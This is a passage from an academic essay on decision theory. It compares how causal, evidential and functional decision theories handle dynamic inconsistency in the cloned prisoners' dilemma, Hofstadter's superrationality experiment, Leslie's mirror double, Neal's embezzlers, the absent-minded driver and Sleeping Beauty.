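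Schwarz's argument covers Monday's payment because the buyer is protecting himself from a later act he can't control. In the single sale, though, the buyer loses money on average through one act he controls completely, so the argument doesn't apply. Defending that act requires defending CDT's way of valuing it.

Making the buyer dynamically consistent doesn't necessarily help either. The table shows what happens if a CDT buyer follows a plan, depending on when he evaluates it.

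| How the buyer decides | On Monday | On Tuesday | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh each day | Pays to cancel | Receives no offer | −$0.20 |
| By the plan that looks best on Monday | Declines | Buys a box | −$0.25 |
| By the plan that looked best before the prediction | Declines | Buys nothing | 0 |

On Monday the prediction has already been made, so buying a box looks better than doing nothing, and a buyer who keeps to Monday's plan loses more on average than one who decides afresh each day. He avoids the loss only if he follows a plan judged from a point before Sunday. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the person deciding on Monday might be the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory. It is then unclear whether he should follow a plan that she would have made.

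The argument requires the seller to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least five cents, but loses about five and a half cents on average. A buyer who could choose a box at random, without the seller foreseeing the result, would make money. But if the seller could see him toss a coin and respond by emptying both boxes, a CDT buyer would not toss it.

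Some defenders of CDT require an option to look best even after the agent knows that he will choose it. Unless the buyer can use an unpredictable coin, no option here meets this requirement. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both look full. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising change. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set least favourable to it. He would then buy nothing, but would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. Their offer is therefore a strong objection to ordinary CDT, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong.

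It also does not show that EDT agents do better in general. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and says that such a case exists for almost any pair of theories. An average loss in one problem is therefore weak evidence against a theory unless something about the problem shows that the agent is making a mistake.

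Oesterheld and Conitzer excuse some dynamic inconsistencies, such as a CDT agent changing its mind after Newcomb's predictor has acted, or an EDT agent doing so after looking into transparent boxes. But the CDT buyer's view changes between Monday and Tuesday only because a later choice has become his present one.

By this standard, a man who refuses to pay after tails has a defence, because he has learned how the coin landed. Before the toss, he would have paid almost $4,950 for a device that bound him to hand over the $100. Unlike Monday's buyer, he would have expected to profit. But if he could have trusted himself to pay, he would have had the same gamble without buying the device.

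## The cloned prisoners' dilemma

In the cloned prisoners' dilemma, both people exist, whereas a man who hands over $100 after tails can benefit only the person he would have been after heads. A machine makes a perfect copy of a man, and the two go to separate rooms. Each chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, without hearing from the other, and cares only about his own payoff. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0.

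Halperin discusses the case in three sentences of an appendix to *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*. He writes that before the copying you would like to commit to cooperating, and afterwards you would like to break the commitment and defect. He is less sure of this example than of the others, because he isn't convinced that the problem is well defined. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the meaning of "my payoff" is much less clear for the man about to enter the machine than for each man in his room afterwards.

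### What the copying changes

When the machine copies the man, it divides both his interests and his control. Each copy now cares only about its own payoff. Any resolution he made beforehand is in both copies, since the machine copies it along with everything else, but a resolution that one copy makes afterwards has no effect on the other.

Suppose each copy controls only his own choice but cares as much about his double's payoff as about his own. He then judges each choice by the sum of the two payoffs. If his double cooperates, cooperating brings a total of 6 and defecting brings 5. If his double defects, cooperating brings 5 and defecting brings 2. Cooperating is better either way, so these copies have no dilemma, even if they follow CDT. Even a copy who cares somewhat less about his double will cooperate whatever he expects the other to do, as long as he gives his double's payoff more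 than two thirds of the weight he gives his own.

Now suppose the copies are selfish, but one copy's answer counts for both. That copy gets 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he cooperates. A CDT agent defects only when the copies are selfish and each chooses separately.

| What the copy cares about | His answer counts for both | Each copy answers for himself |
|---|---|---|
| Both payoffs equally | Cooperates | Cooperates |
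| Only his own payoff | Cooperates | Defects |

In other choices, the division of interests is enough on its own to produce dynamic inconsistency. The discussion below Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be duplicated. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other. If the egoist gives himself an equal chance of being either copy, the first option is worth ½ to him beforehand and the second is worth 1, so he hopes the chooser will take the second. The chooser, also an egoist, takes the first. EDT and CDT agents choose alike here, because the other copy makes no choice that could match the chooser's or depend on it. This egoist resembles Strotz's consumer more than the hitchhiker, because his earlier and later selves want different things.

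Dai's post also bears on what it means for a copy to care only about himself. One design he considers for a selfish agent starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation it makes, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Two copies with this design in identical rooms would have made the same observations, so they would still care about each other and would cooperate. Their interests would diverge only when one of them noticed something the other didn't, such as a crack in the ceiling of just one room.

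Neal goes further in discussing people who might be simulations, doubting that a simulated person could coherently have no concern for the real one. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about his own future either. If he is right, perfect copies would not be selfish in the way the problem requires. But a man's future self develops from him, while he and his double both developed from the same earlier man. That difference seems enough to make sense of selfishness between copies, and the rest of the discussion assumes that each cares only about the man in his own room.

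### The best plan beforehand

Before the copying, the man can give both copies an instruction. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be either of them, and the instruction is to cooperate with probability p, with each copy rolling his own die. His expected payoff is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

Hofstadter (1985) gives this formula in *Metamagical Themas* for two players who reason alike. Its value rises all the way from 1, when both always defect, to 3, when both always cooperate, so the best plan is to always cooperate, as Halperin assumes.

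This depends on the payoffs. Hofstadter leaves his readers to work out what happens when the temptation to defect is stronger. Suppose a lone defector gets 8 instead of 5. The expected payoff becomes

3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 6p − 4p²

which is highest when p is ¾. Cooperating three times in four is worth 3.25, a little more than certain cooperation. If both copies can see the same coin, they can do better still by using it to decide who defects. One of them gets 8 and the other 0, so the plan is worth 4 beforehand. In the original game, the shared coin would be worth only 2.5. Either kind of randomizing helps only if a lone defector and his victim together receive more than two cooperators do.

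The figure of 3.25 also depends on the two dice falling independently. If the rooms are perfect duplicates and nothing in them happens by chance, the dice will land alike, and the copies will either both cooperate or both defect. In that case, the man does best not to randomize. Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which independent randomizing helps, where the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The person does best to take one box with a probability very slightly below 1, which raises the expected payoff eight cents above the million dollars they would get by always taking one box.

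The man's wish to cooperate also depends on whom he expects to be. Suppose he expects to be the one who stays on the table, and thinks the machine will merely build somebody else who looks like him. If he could give the two men different instructions, he would want the one on the table to defect and the other to cooperate, which would bring him 5. He wants both to cooperate only if he cares about them equally or can't instruct them separately. Halperin was right to be uneasy about the problem, although both gaps are easy to fill by stipulating the missing details.

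### Choosing in separate rooms

A CDT agent defects after the copying, as he would against a stranger. His copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 unit. Before the copying, a pill that makes anyone who takes it cooperate would be worth nearly 2 units to him, because its effect would pass to both copies. After the copying, taking the pill would leave him worse off, because it would affect only the copy who took it. The CDT agent is therefore dynamically inconsistent, as Halperin claims.

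An EDT agent treats his own choice as evidence of his double's. Let q be the probability that the two choices match, whichever choice he makes. We can write T for the payoff from defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating alone. Cooperating is worth qR + (1 − q)S and defecting is worth qP + (1 − q)T, so he cooperates when

q > (T − S) / ((R − P) + (T − S))

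With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an EDT agent cooperates if the probability that the copies match is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If that probability is 90 per cent, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting has one of 1.4. Perfect copies are certain to match, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. Raising the highest payoff from 5 to 8 raises the threshold to 80 per cent. Once in his room, the EDT agent still wants to do what he had hoped he would do, so he does not need the pill.

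FDT also recommends cooperating when the copies run the same decision procedure, because an FDT agent supposes that if the procedure gave a different answer, it would do so in both rooms. MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement with CDT to an ambiguity in what it means to change one's own policy. Their twins are programs with identical source code. Changing a twin's policy could mean changing what the code produces on one machine, which would leave the other twin as it was, or changing what the code produces wherever it runs. On the first reading, the twins' policies have a common cause but do not influence each other, so even updateless CDT defects. Disregarding one's observations makes no difference, since neither twin has observed anything that distinguishes its position.

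However, a CDT agent would cooperate if he followed the plan that looked best before he entered the machine, because at that time the plan would have influenced both copies. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer likewise had to judge his plans as of a time before the seller's prediction.

The game with the larger temptation is also a problem for EDT. Suppose the shared coin has assigned the man on the left to defect and the man on the right to cooperate. If the man on the right follows the plan, he gets 0. Because he and his double now have different instructions, his cooperating would not be evidence that his double will cooperate, and he expects 1 from defecting. (If his disobedience were evidence that his double is disobedient too, he would have even more reason to defect, since his double would then cooperate and he would get 8.) He therefore abandons a plan that he thought best before the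 copying, even though the plan already covered this result of the coin toss.

Separate dice cause less difficulty. A man whose die tells him to cooperate expects 2.25 if both men obey their dice. If he overrides the die and defects, he should expect that his double would also defect if told to cooperate, so each gets 1. An EDT agent who reasons like this will obey the die.

Hofstadter imagines a contest with twenty entrants who can't communicate. An entrant wins a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. If they all reason alike, each does best to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number, which gives each a slightly less than 2 per cent chance of the prize. Many people object that someone who rolls badly has nothing to lose by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that such a person never really decided to abide by the die.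 McClennen's resolute chooser would agree, but a sophisticated chooser would say that he can't decide to abide by the die in the first place, because he would have nothing to lose by ignoring a bad roll.

An updateless agent could keep to the coin's assignment, because the plan was worth 4 before the copying. But he has to go back to his earlier interests as well as his earlier beliefs. If "my payoff" in his calculation already means the payoff of the man on the right, forgetting how the coin fell won't help, since he never had a reason to want that man to get 0. Dai raises this problem for selfish agents generally. They could keep their current selfish values or go back to earlier ones, but an agent of the design described above would not be selfish at all if it went all the way back.

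### Two Newcomb problems side by side

CDT and EDT disagree about the clones for the same reason they disagree about Newcomb's boxes. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. He changed the prisoners' payoffs to make this easier to see. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box. If he leaves it, he gains nothing himself, but his partner gets $1,000,000.

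Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars. He may also receive a million, but only if his partner leaves the thousand, and nothing he does now can affect whether he receives it. Newcomb's problem is the same, except that he gets the million only if someone predicted that *he* would leave the thousand.

Lewis closes this gap in several steps. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the money depends on some process that could have been used to predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the person in a replica of his situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or an arrangement of beads on an abacus, and it doesn't have to be very reliable. A prisoner's most easily available replica is his partner, who is in the same predicament.

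Lewis calculates how reliable the replica must be for CDT and EDT to disagree. The average of its accuracy for people who take the thousand and its accuracy for people who leave it must be above (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small sum to the large one. With his sums, that is 50.05 per cent, and putting his payoffs into the formula for q gives the same figure. Lewis concludes that the problem isn't confined to science fiction, since prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But his ratio of a million dollars to a thousand is unusual. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who matches one's choice 60 per cent of the time is not nearly similar enough to make an EDT agent cooperate. Lewis allows for this in a note, where he says that both theories recommend defecting if the partners are too unlike or the thousand is worth too much relative to the million.

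Lewis thought that a prisoner should always take the thousand, however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. His reason is that the partner would have done the same thing either way, so taking the thousand leaves the prisoner a thousand better off. Lewis accepts the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem, and anyone who accepts it there ought to accept it for the prisoners.

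Lewis's argument is a problem for Halperin whichever choice is right. Halperin's diagnosis requires an earlier time when the agent could have helped himself by making a commitment, and Lewis's prisoners have no such time. If two strangers happen to think alike, neither could ever have influenced the other by secretly binding himself, so a CDT prisoner who defects is not departing from any earlier wish to bind himself. Yet CDT and EDT still disagree about what he should do. The clones have an earlier time only because they used to be one man, and Newcomb's player has one only because the predictor examined him first. Dynamic inconsistency is therefore a good description of what happens to a CDT agent who enters the copying machine, but it can't fully explain why his choice is puzzling.

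### Does reason give everyone the same answer?

Hofstadter thought that ordinary people could rely on each other as clones do if they reasoned well enough. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to send back a single answer, to cooperate or defect, which would count in a game against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were the original ones, paid in real dollars. Each friend would get $57 if everybody cooperated and $19 if everybody defected.

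Hofstadter reasoned that if logic settles what to do, it settles it the same way for everyone. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither has influenced the other. Rational players will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each would prefer that all cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they see this and rely on one another to see it. He says they should cooperate even when the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. Similarly, a child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her belief about what the other children wrote without changing their papers.

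Fourteen of the friends defected and received $43 each. Six cooperated and received $15 each. The argument had persuaded few of the six: one had tossed a coin, and another said he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Each cooperator met another cooperator in 5 of his 19 games, and each defector met a cooperator in 6. Anyone who knew these figures would have had no reason to treat his own choice as a sign of the others' choices, so an EDT agent who knew them would have defected too. The friends, though bright, were far from being copies of each other, so the experiment doesn't show what copies should do.

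Hofstadter's argument has a gap, because Lewis could agree that all rational players give the same answer and add that the answer is to defect. Hofstadter admits that it is misleading to talk of choosing here, since children don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is. But if the answer is fixed in that way, a player's wish for everyone to cooperate doesn't make cooperation the right answer, any more than a child's wishes determine the quotient. Hofstadter needs a further principle, that the right answer is the one that would be best if everybody gave it, and Lewis rejects that principle. FDT contains a similar principle, because an FDT agent compares what would follow from each output of a procedure that it shares with others. MacAskill and Schwarz questioned whether such comparisons make sense.

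Clones do at least remove Hofstadter's assumption that his friends reason flawlessly, which he needs because he expects them to agree only on the correct answer. Perfect copies in identical rooms will agree even if they reason badly. Lewis notes that two prisoners can be alike because they are irrational in the same ways.

### Throwing two stones

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, tries to show what is wrong with the argument for defecting by imagining a more extreme case of copying. A man crossing a plain comes to what looks like an enormous mirror. He puts out his hand and touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, so on the other side stands his double, who will always move exactly as he does.

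The man doesn't cause his double's movements. If he sees a snake creeping up on the double, he is frightened because a matching snake must be behind him, and the double runs because of the double's own fear. But if the man wants a bird killed on the double's side, he can kill one on his own side. Leslie says that the man "quasi-causes" the second death, and thinks that quasi-causing is as useful as causing for someone who wants to make sure that a thing happens. The double also quasi-causes the first death.

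Leslie then puts the man opposite a computer replica of himself in a prisoners' dilemma. The man gets a thousand minutes of freedom if both confess and a million if neither does. Whatever the replica does, he will be a thousand minutes better off if he confesses. Leslie answers that one could say the same if the other player were an actor trying to imitate the man. If pressing a button usually causes the actor to press the matching button, nobody should confess on the ground that he will do better whatever the actor does. That reasoning works only if the two acts are disconnected, and Leslie thinks the replica's act is connected to the man's as firmly as the actor's is.

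Lewis can reply that the reasoning fails for the actor because the actor's act is an effect of the man's, whereas the replica's act isn't. Leslie's comparison shows that the reasoning requires the two acts to be independent in some way, but not that it requires more than causal independence.

The disagreement is about what to keep fixed when supposing that the man acts differently. In Leslie's universe, he can't throw a stone while his double stands still unless the symmetry breaks. Leslie keeps the symmetry fixed and concludes that if the man had thrown, the double would have thrown as well. Lewis's view keeps the double's act fixed, since nothing the man does can affect it, and accepts that the symmetry would have failed. Each supposition changes something the man has no causal power over. For perfect copies, Leslie's is more natural, because almost all we know about the double is that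 he matches the man. A CDT agent has to decide by comparing outcomes in which the copies act differently, although he is certain they won't. This is coherent, since a man who is certain he won't jump off a bridge can still consider what would happen if he did. But it means the agent's reason for defecting refers to a gain he knows he will never receive.

Leslie doesn't count every correlation as quasi-causing. Suppose a gene makes people smoke and gives them a disease. Leslie accepts that a smoker quasi-causes his identical twin to smoke, but not that the smoker quasi-causes the twin to have the gene or the disease. On his account, quasi-causing holds between behaviours with similar causes, but not between a behaviour and its causes. This lets him avoid the crude form of EDT on which people shouldn't chew gum. But he gives little argument for this restriction. If one twin's smoking guarantees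 anything, it guarantees the shared gene as surely as it guarantees that the other twin smokes. FDT offers a better reason for a similar restriction, because two people can run the same decision procedure, and a gene isn't the output of a decision procedure.

Leslie also extends his conclusion to imperfect replicas. He argues that, with his payoffs, a man should keep quiet even if the replica's choice differs from his own 49 per cent of the time. Leslie sees no difference between a replica that errs because of a faulty power supply and one that errs equally often because it is crude. This is right for an EDT agent, but the difference may be large for an FDT agent, because the first replica runs the agent's decision procedure whenever the power is steady, while the second may not run it at all.

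### Strangers who resemble each other

In August 2026, Neal argued that ordinary people in a prisoners' dilemma should defect even when their choices are correlated. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. On the last morning, each learns that she can cancel the payment she arranged and send herself $1,000. They are purely selfish and will never meet again.

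Alice doesn't know what share of embezzlers would cooperate. If she thinks of herself as typical, cooperating should raise her estimate of that share, and so her confidence that Sue will cooperate. EDT tells her to cooperate if her choice moves the probability that Sue will cooperate by more than 0.05 percentage points in each direction. Neal calculates that it will, unless Alice already knows about as much as if she had watched a thousand embezzlers, half of whom cooperated.

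The result depends heavily on the size of the million. Suppose a player in the original game considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. His cooperation raises the chance that a stranger will cooperate from 1/2 to 2/3, and his defection lowers it to 1/3. The chance of matching is therefore 2/3, which is below the 5/7 needed to favor cooperation. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting about 2.33, so he defects even though his own choice is his only evidence about what other people do.

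Neal's main argument is that cooperators do worse than defectors when members of a single population are paired at random. Both are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. They therefore lack the argument available to one-boxers, who can at least point out that they leave with more money than two-boxers.

Cooperators can average more than defectors if there are several groups and people meet only members of their own. With two groups of equal size, one with 90 per cent cooperators and the other with 10 per cent, cooperators will average $820,000 and defectors $181,000. Yet within each group defectors make $1,000 more. Neal argues that Alice should defect whichever group she is in, because she can't choose her group. He thinks that people who find this disturbing are reacting to the embezzlers' complete indifference to each other, which is a moral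 matter.

This is a strong argument about strangers. Neal explains the correlation between Alice and Sue by common influences that acted long before either began to deliberate, and cites actual people who resembled Alice in those respects, defected and did better. Neal also observes that Sue is no better a replica of Alice than of any other embezzler of the same type, so she is unlike a predictor who has examined Alice in particular.

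None of this carries over to perfect copies. Each pair of clones is its own group, and both members make the same choice, so we can't find a clone who defected and did better than his cooperating double. The comparison that supports defecting among strangers therefore can't be made among clones. A CDT agent can only fall back on Lewis's claim about what would have happened, which no one's actual winnings support.

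### When the copies have diverged

Real copies would soon start to differ, because one room would be slightly warmer or one man would remember a different line from the same song. After a year they would have different friends and opinions, and would fall somewhere between Leslie's double and Neal's embezzlers.

Suppose the man knows before the copying that the two will play a year later, and that each will then think there is a 60 per cent chance that the other makes the same choice. In the original game, cooperating will be worth 1.8 to an EDT agent and defecting 2.6, so both copies will defect and get 1 each. Before the copying, he would prefer that both cooperate and get 3 each. An EDT agent is therefore dynamically inconsistent in this case and, expecting to defect, would pay for the pill, as a CDT agent would. He can do without the pill only if the copies will still be sufficiently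 alike when they play.

The copies' general similarity matters less than whether they make this decision in the same way. One may have learned Portuguese and the other the cello without either changing his mind about prisoners' dilemmas. They would then draw different pictures if asked to, but would still make the same choice about whether to cooperate. A single conversation with a follower of Lewis could do more to make their choices differ than a year on different continents. An FDT agent needs to know whether the two still run the same procedure on this problem, and nobody has said exactly how much a procedure can change before it becomes a different one.

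The copies may choose differently if one learns something the other doesn't, even if they still reason in the same way. Suppose one opens an envelope and finds that his double has cooperated. His own choice is no longer evidence of anything he doesn't know, so an EDT agent compares 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating and defects, just as he takes both boxes when he can see the million in the transparent box. Before the copying, he would have wanted to rule out defecting in this situation, because a double who expected it would have had less reason to cooperate. Whether he follows CDT or EDT, a man who can't be sure that his copies will stay alike, or that neither will see the other's answer, therefore has good reason to follow Halperin's advice and bind himself before he enters the machine.

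## The absent-minded driver

A person can face the same choice twice without being copied, if he forgets having made it the first time. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his late drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that he has no way of keeping count and that at either exit he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

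Because the driver can't tell the exits apart, he can only plan to leave at every exit or to drive on at every exit. If he plans to leave, he will turn off at the first exit and get 0. If he plans to drive on, he will reach the motel and get 1, so he plans to drive on.

When he comes to an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since on his plan he passes both. Leaving is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and driving on is worth 1. He now wants to leave, although his preferences haven't changed and he was certain in the bar that he would reach an exit.

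Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't check it again unless his tastes or information change. The second is that he should always do whatever has the highest expected value given his present beliefs. The second principle doesn't give the driver a stable answer. If he is someone who takes the exit, he would have left at the first one, so this must be the first exit and he should drive on.

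An EDT driver avoids this circularity. Leaving would be evidence that he leaves at every exit, and therefore that he is at the first. He therefore values leaving at 0 and driving on at 1. A CDT driver takes his location as given and wants to leave as long as he thinks he would have driven on before.

### Letting chance decide

The driver can do better by rolling a die at each exit. If he drives on with probability p each time, his journey is worth

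p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each exit has an expected payoff of 1.25. The best strategy is to continue with probability p = ⅔, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. The driver must randomize again at each exit, because a single roll in the bar could only choose between the two fixed plans. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing in this way can beat every fixed plan only for someone who may forget whether he has already faced the present choice.

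The inconsistency seems to survive. On the new plan he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so at an exit he should think he is at the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders p and assumes that his new choice will apply at both exits. Its value is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The first bracket is the value of a journey with both exits ahead, and the second is the value when only the second exit is left. The sum is highest at p = ⅓, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned ⅔, so he wants to leave more often than he planned. Yet a driver who drives on with probability ⅓ at every exit averages 1, the same as one who always goes to the motel.

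A driver who foresees that he will reason this way can look for a plan that he won't want to revise. The only such plan is to drive on with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. A device that bound him to the original plan would therefore be worth about 0.15 to him, while one that counted exits would be worth far more because it would get him home every time.

### Counting the same turning twice

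In nine typical journeys on the original plan, the driver leaves at the first exit three times and gets nothing. On the other six he reaches the second exit, where he turns off for home twice and continues to the motel four times. The nine journeys bring 12 in total, or 4/3 each. But they include fifteen visits to an exit, nine to the first and six to the second. When the driver averages over visits, he counts each of the six longer journeys twice at its full value, and gets 24/15 = 1.6.

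Suppose he now considers p = ⅓. His nine visits to the first exit are worth 9 in total, which already includes what he would gain by turning off more often at the second. He then adds 18 for the six visits to the second exit, so he counts the benefit of leaving there twice but the harm of leaving at the first exit only once. He has also taken the six visits from his old plan, whereas with p = ⅓ he would reach the second exit on only three journeys in nine.

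In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. They argue that at one exit the driver can determine only what he does there, so he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed. At the first exit, leaving is worth 0 and driving on is worth 2 on average, because he then has a one-in-three chance of turning off for home (worth 4) and otherwise reaches the motel (worth 1). Driving on therefore gains him 2 at the first exit. At the second exit it loses him 3, because he gets 1 instead of 4. In nine trips he can expect to reach the first exit nine times and the second six times, so the gains and losses balance. Leaving and driving on are each worth 1.6 on average, and he has no reason to depart from his plan.

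If the driver changes p slightly, the value of his journey changes by the effect at the first exit plus the effect at the second, weighted by how often he gets there. These effects cancel at the best p, which explains the balance. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that an agent who has beliefs of this kind and holds his conduct on other visits fixed will never want to depart from a plan that was best beforehand.

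In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one reasonable way to think, but not the only one. Aumann and his colleagues had mocked as a "mysterious psychic process" the idea that a driver could control what he does at a later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process convinces a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles later. CDT and EDT disagree in the same way.

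They also imagine a computer program that chooses p for the driver. At an exit, he may replace it with one that drives on with a different probability for the rest of the journey, without giving him another choice. Here his choice at the first exit does control what happens at the second. If he is sure that he left the program alone at any earlier exit, CDT supports the calculation that favoured ⅓. But a driver who replaces the program whenever he can will always do so at the first exit, so he never faces the choice at the second, and his average payoff is 1. So even control over the later exit doesn't justify switching to ⅓, unless he can believe that he would have left the program alone at the first exit.

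Holding the driver's choice at the other exit fixed doesn't help if he can't randomize, because leaving is still worth 2 to him and driving on is worth 1. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, since a rational person may have no way to randomize.

A bad plan can also pass the method's test. Suppose a man chooses left or right twice, and has forgotten his first choice when he makes the second. He gets 2 if he goes right both times, 1 if he goes left both times and nothing otherwise. If he expects to go left on the other occasion, going left is best now, so a plan to go left twice passes even though going right twice would give him twice as much. The driver avoids this problem because only the best plan passes in his case. Aumann and his colleagues reply that someone so forgetful can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage.

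### Which exit is this?

The driver's problem involves self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is rather than about what the world is like. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry replace the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car. At each of two exits, the car is equally likely to leave or drive on. At the start, the passenger gives it a ¼ chance of passing both. At an exit, he thinks he is at the first with probability ⅔, so the chance that the car will pass both rises to ⅔ × ¼ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅓, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn.

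If someone offers the driver a $30 ticket that pays $100 when the car passes both exits, he should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, and buy it at an exit, where it gains $3.33 on average. His later choice is consistent with his plan, even though the probability has changed, because a plan to buy a ticket at every exit he reaches is worth $5 on average from the start. That plan gives him two tickets on journeys that reach the second exit, which might win, and only one on those that end at the first.

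The best-known problem of this kind is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Halfers answer ½, because she always knew that she would wake. Thirders answer ⅓, because in a long series of experiments only one in three wakings would follow heads.

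Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, treats the absent-minded driver as a close relative of this problem. In his version, Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If the price is x and she cares about her total winnings, a plan to buy is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

so before the experiment she wants to buy at any price below about 67 pence.

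How much she pays when she wakes depends on both her belief and her decision theory. A CDT agent considers only the coupon in front of her. An EDT agent expects that if she buys now, she will also buy at any other waking. The driver's choice also depends on both his belief and his decision theory. A thirder gives every visit to an exit equal weight, so he believes he is at the first exit with probability 3/5. A halfer gives every journey its ordinary weight and divides that weight equally among the journey's visits, so he believes he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. The table shows what each agent prefers.

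| Agent | Driver at an exit who had planned to drive on with probability ⅔ | Highest price Beauty will pay |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, thirder | Keeps to ⅔ | 67 pence |
| CDT, halfer | Would rather drive on for certain | 50 pence |
| EDT, thirder | Would rather use 0.53 | 80 pence |
| EDT, halfer | Keeps to ⅔ | 67 pence |

The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer both keep to their plans, and they avoid double counting in different ways. The CDT thirder gives extra weight to worlds with more decisions, but credits each decision only with its own effects. The EDT halfer gives each world its ordinary weight, but credits a choice with its effects on every occasion. The EDT thirder makes both adjustments and so counts some results twice. As a result, at 75 pence Beauty buys coupons that lose her 12.5 pence on average. The CDT halfer makes neither adjustment, and turns down coupons that would have made her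 money.

Armstrong notes that an EDT agent who is a halfer generally acts like a CDT agent who is a thirder, so nobody can infer Beauty's beliefs or her decision theory from what she buys alone. He proposes that agents who know their decisions are linked should do without self-locating probabilities and compare the possible joint decisions, using only the probabilities everyone agrees on, such as a half for the coin. Under this approach, the driver again maximises 4p − 3p². Armstrong calls his theory a version of updateless decision theory and FDT for problems of this sort. An FDT driver also evaluates the whole journey, so he doesn't need a belief about which exit he has reached.

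The pairings are an incomplete guide to how an agent should choose. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which EDT agents, whether halfers or thirders, accept bets that together guarantee a loss. His argument requires an act to be evidence of what the agent would do with different but symmetric information, not just with the same information. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that CDT thirders always maximize their expected payout, as judged beforehand, in games where the payoffs from separate decisions add up, while CDT halfers sometimes don't. It adds that this may not settle which belief is correct, because an agent can act strangely for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. The result also doesn't cover the driver's game, which isn't additive because what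 he gains by driving on at the first exit depends on what he does at the second.

### Two decisions with one interest

Among the clones, a CDT agent broke the plan only when each copy cared about himself alone. The driver's two decisions can't conflict in this way, because there is one journey with one result and he wants the same thing at both exits. Yet the CDT driver without a die abandons his plan, as do some drivers with one. Dynamic inconsistency therefore doesn't require a conflict of interest between selves who choose in parallel, just as it didn't require one between the hitchhiker's earlier and later selves.

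Shared interests remove the temptation to exploit the other self, but the agent still has to decide what to assume about that self's choice. The man choosing between left and right wants the same outcome as his other self, yet his best choice can depend on this assumption. Two clones who cared equally about each other could likewise both choose the worse option if each expected the other to choose it.

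The driver's problem also requires no predictor. *absent minded driver dilemma*, an article on LessWrong, points out that his two decisions are correlated only because his memory is poor. Newcomb's player can wonder whether the predictor made a mistake, and a clone can wonder how much his double has come to differ from him. The driver has less room for doubt because he brings the same beliefs, wishes and way of reasoning to both exits. If he uses a die to decide, it can land differently at each exit, but the probability he chooses should be the same.

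Halperin's remedy of binding oneself early works well here. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, but they say that committing oneself to the plan that is best beforehand is obviously right. They leave open whether a driver who hasn't bound himself has a reason to follow that plan.

### Games for forgetful players

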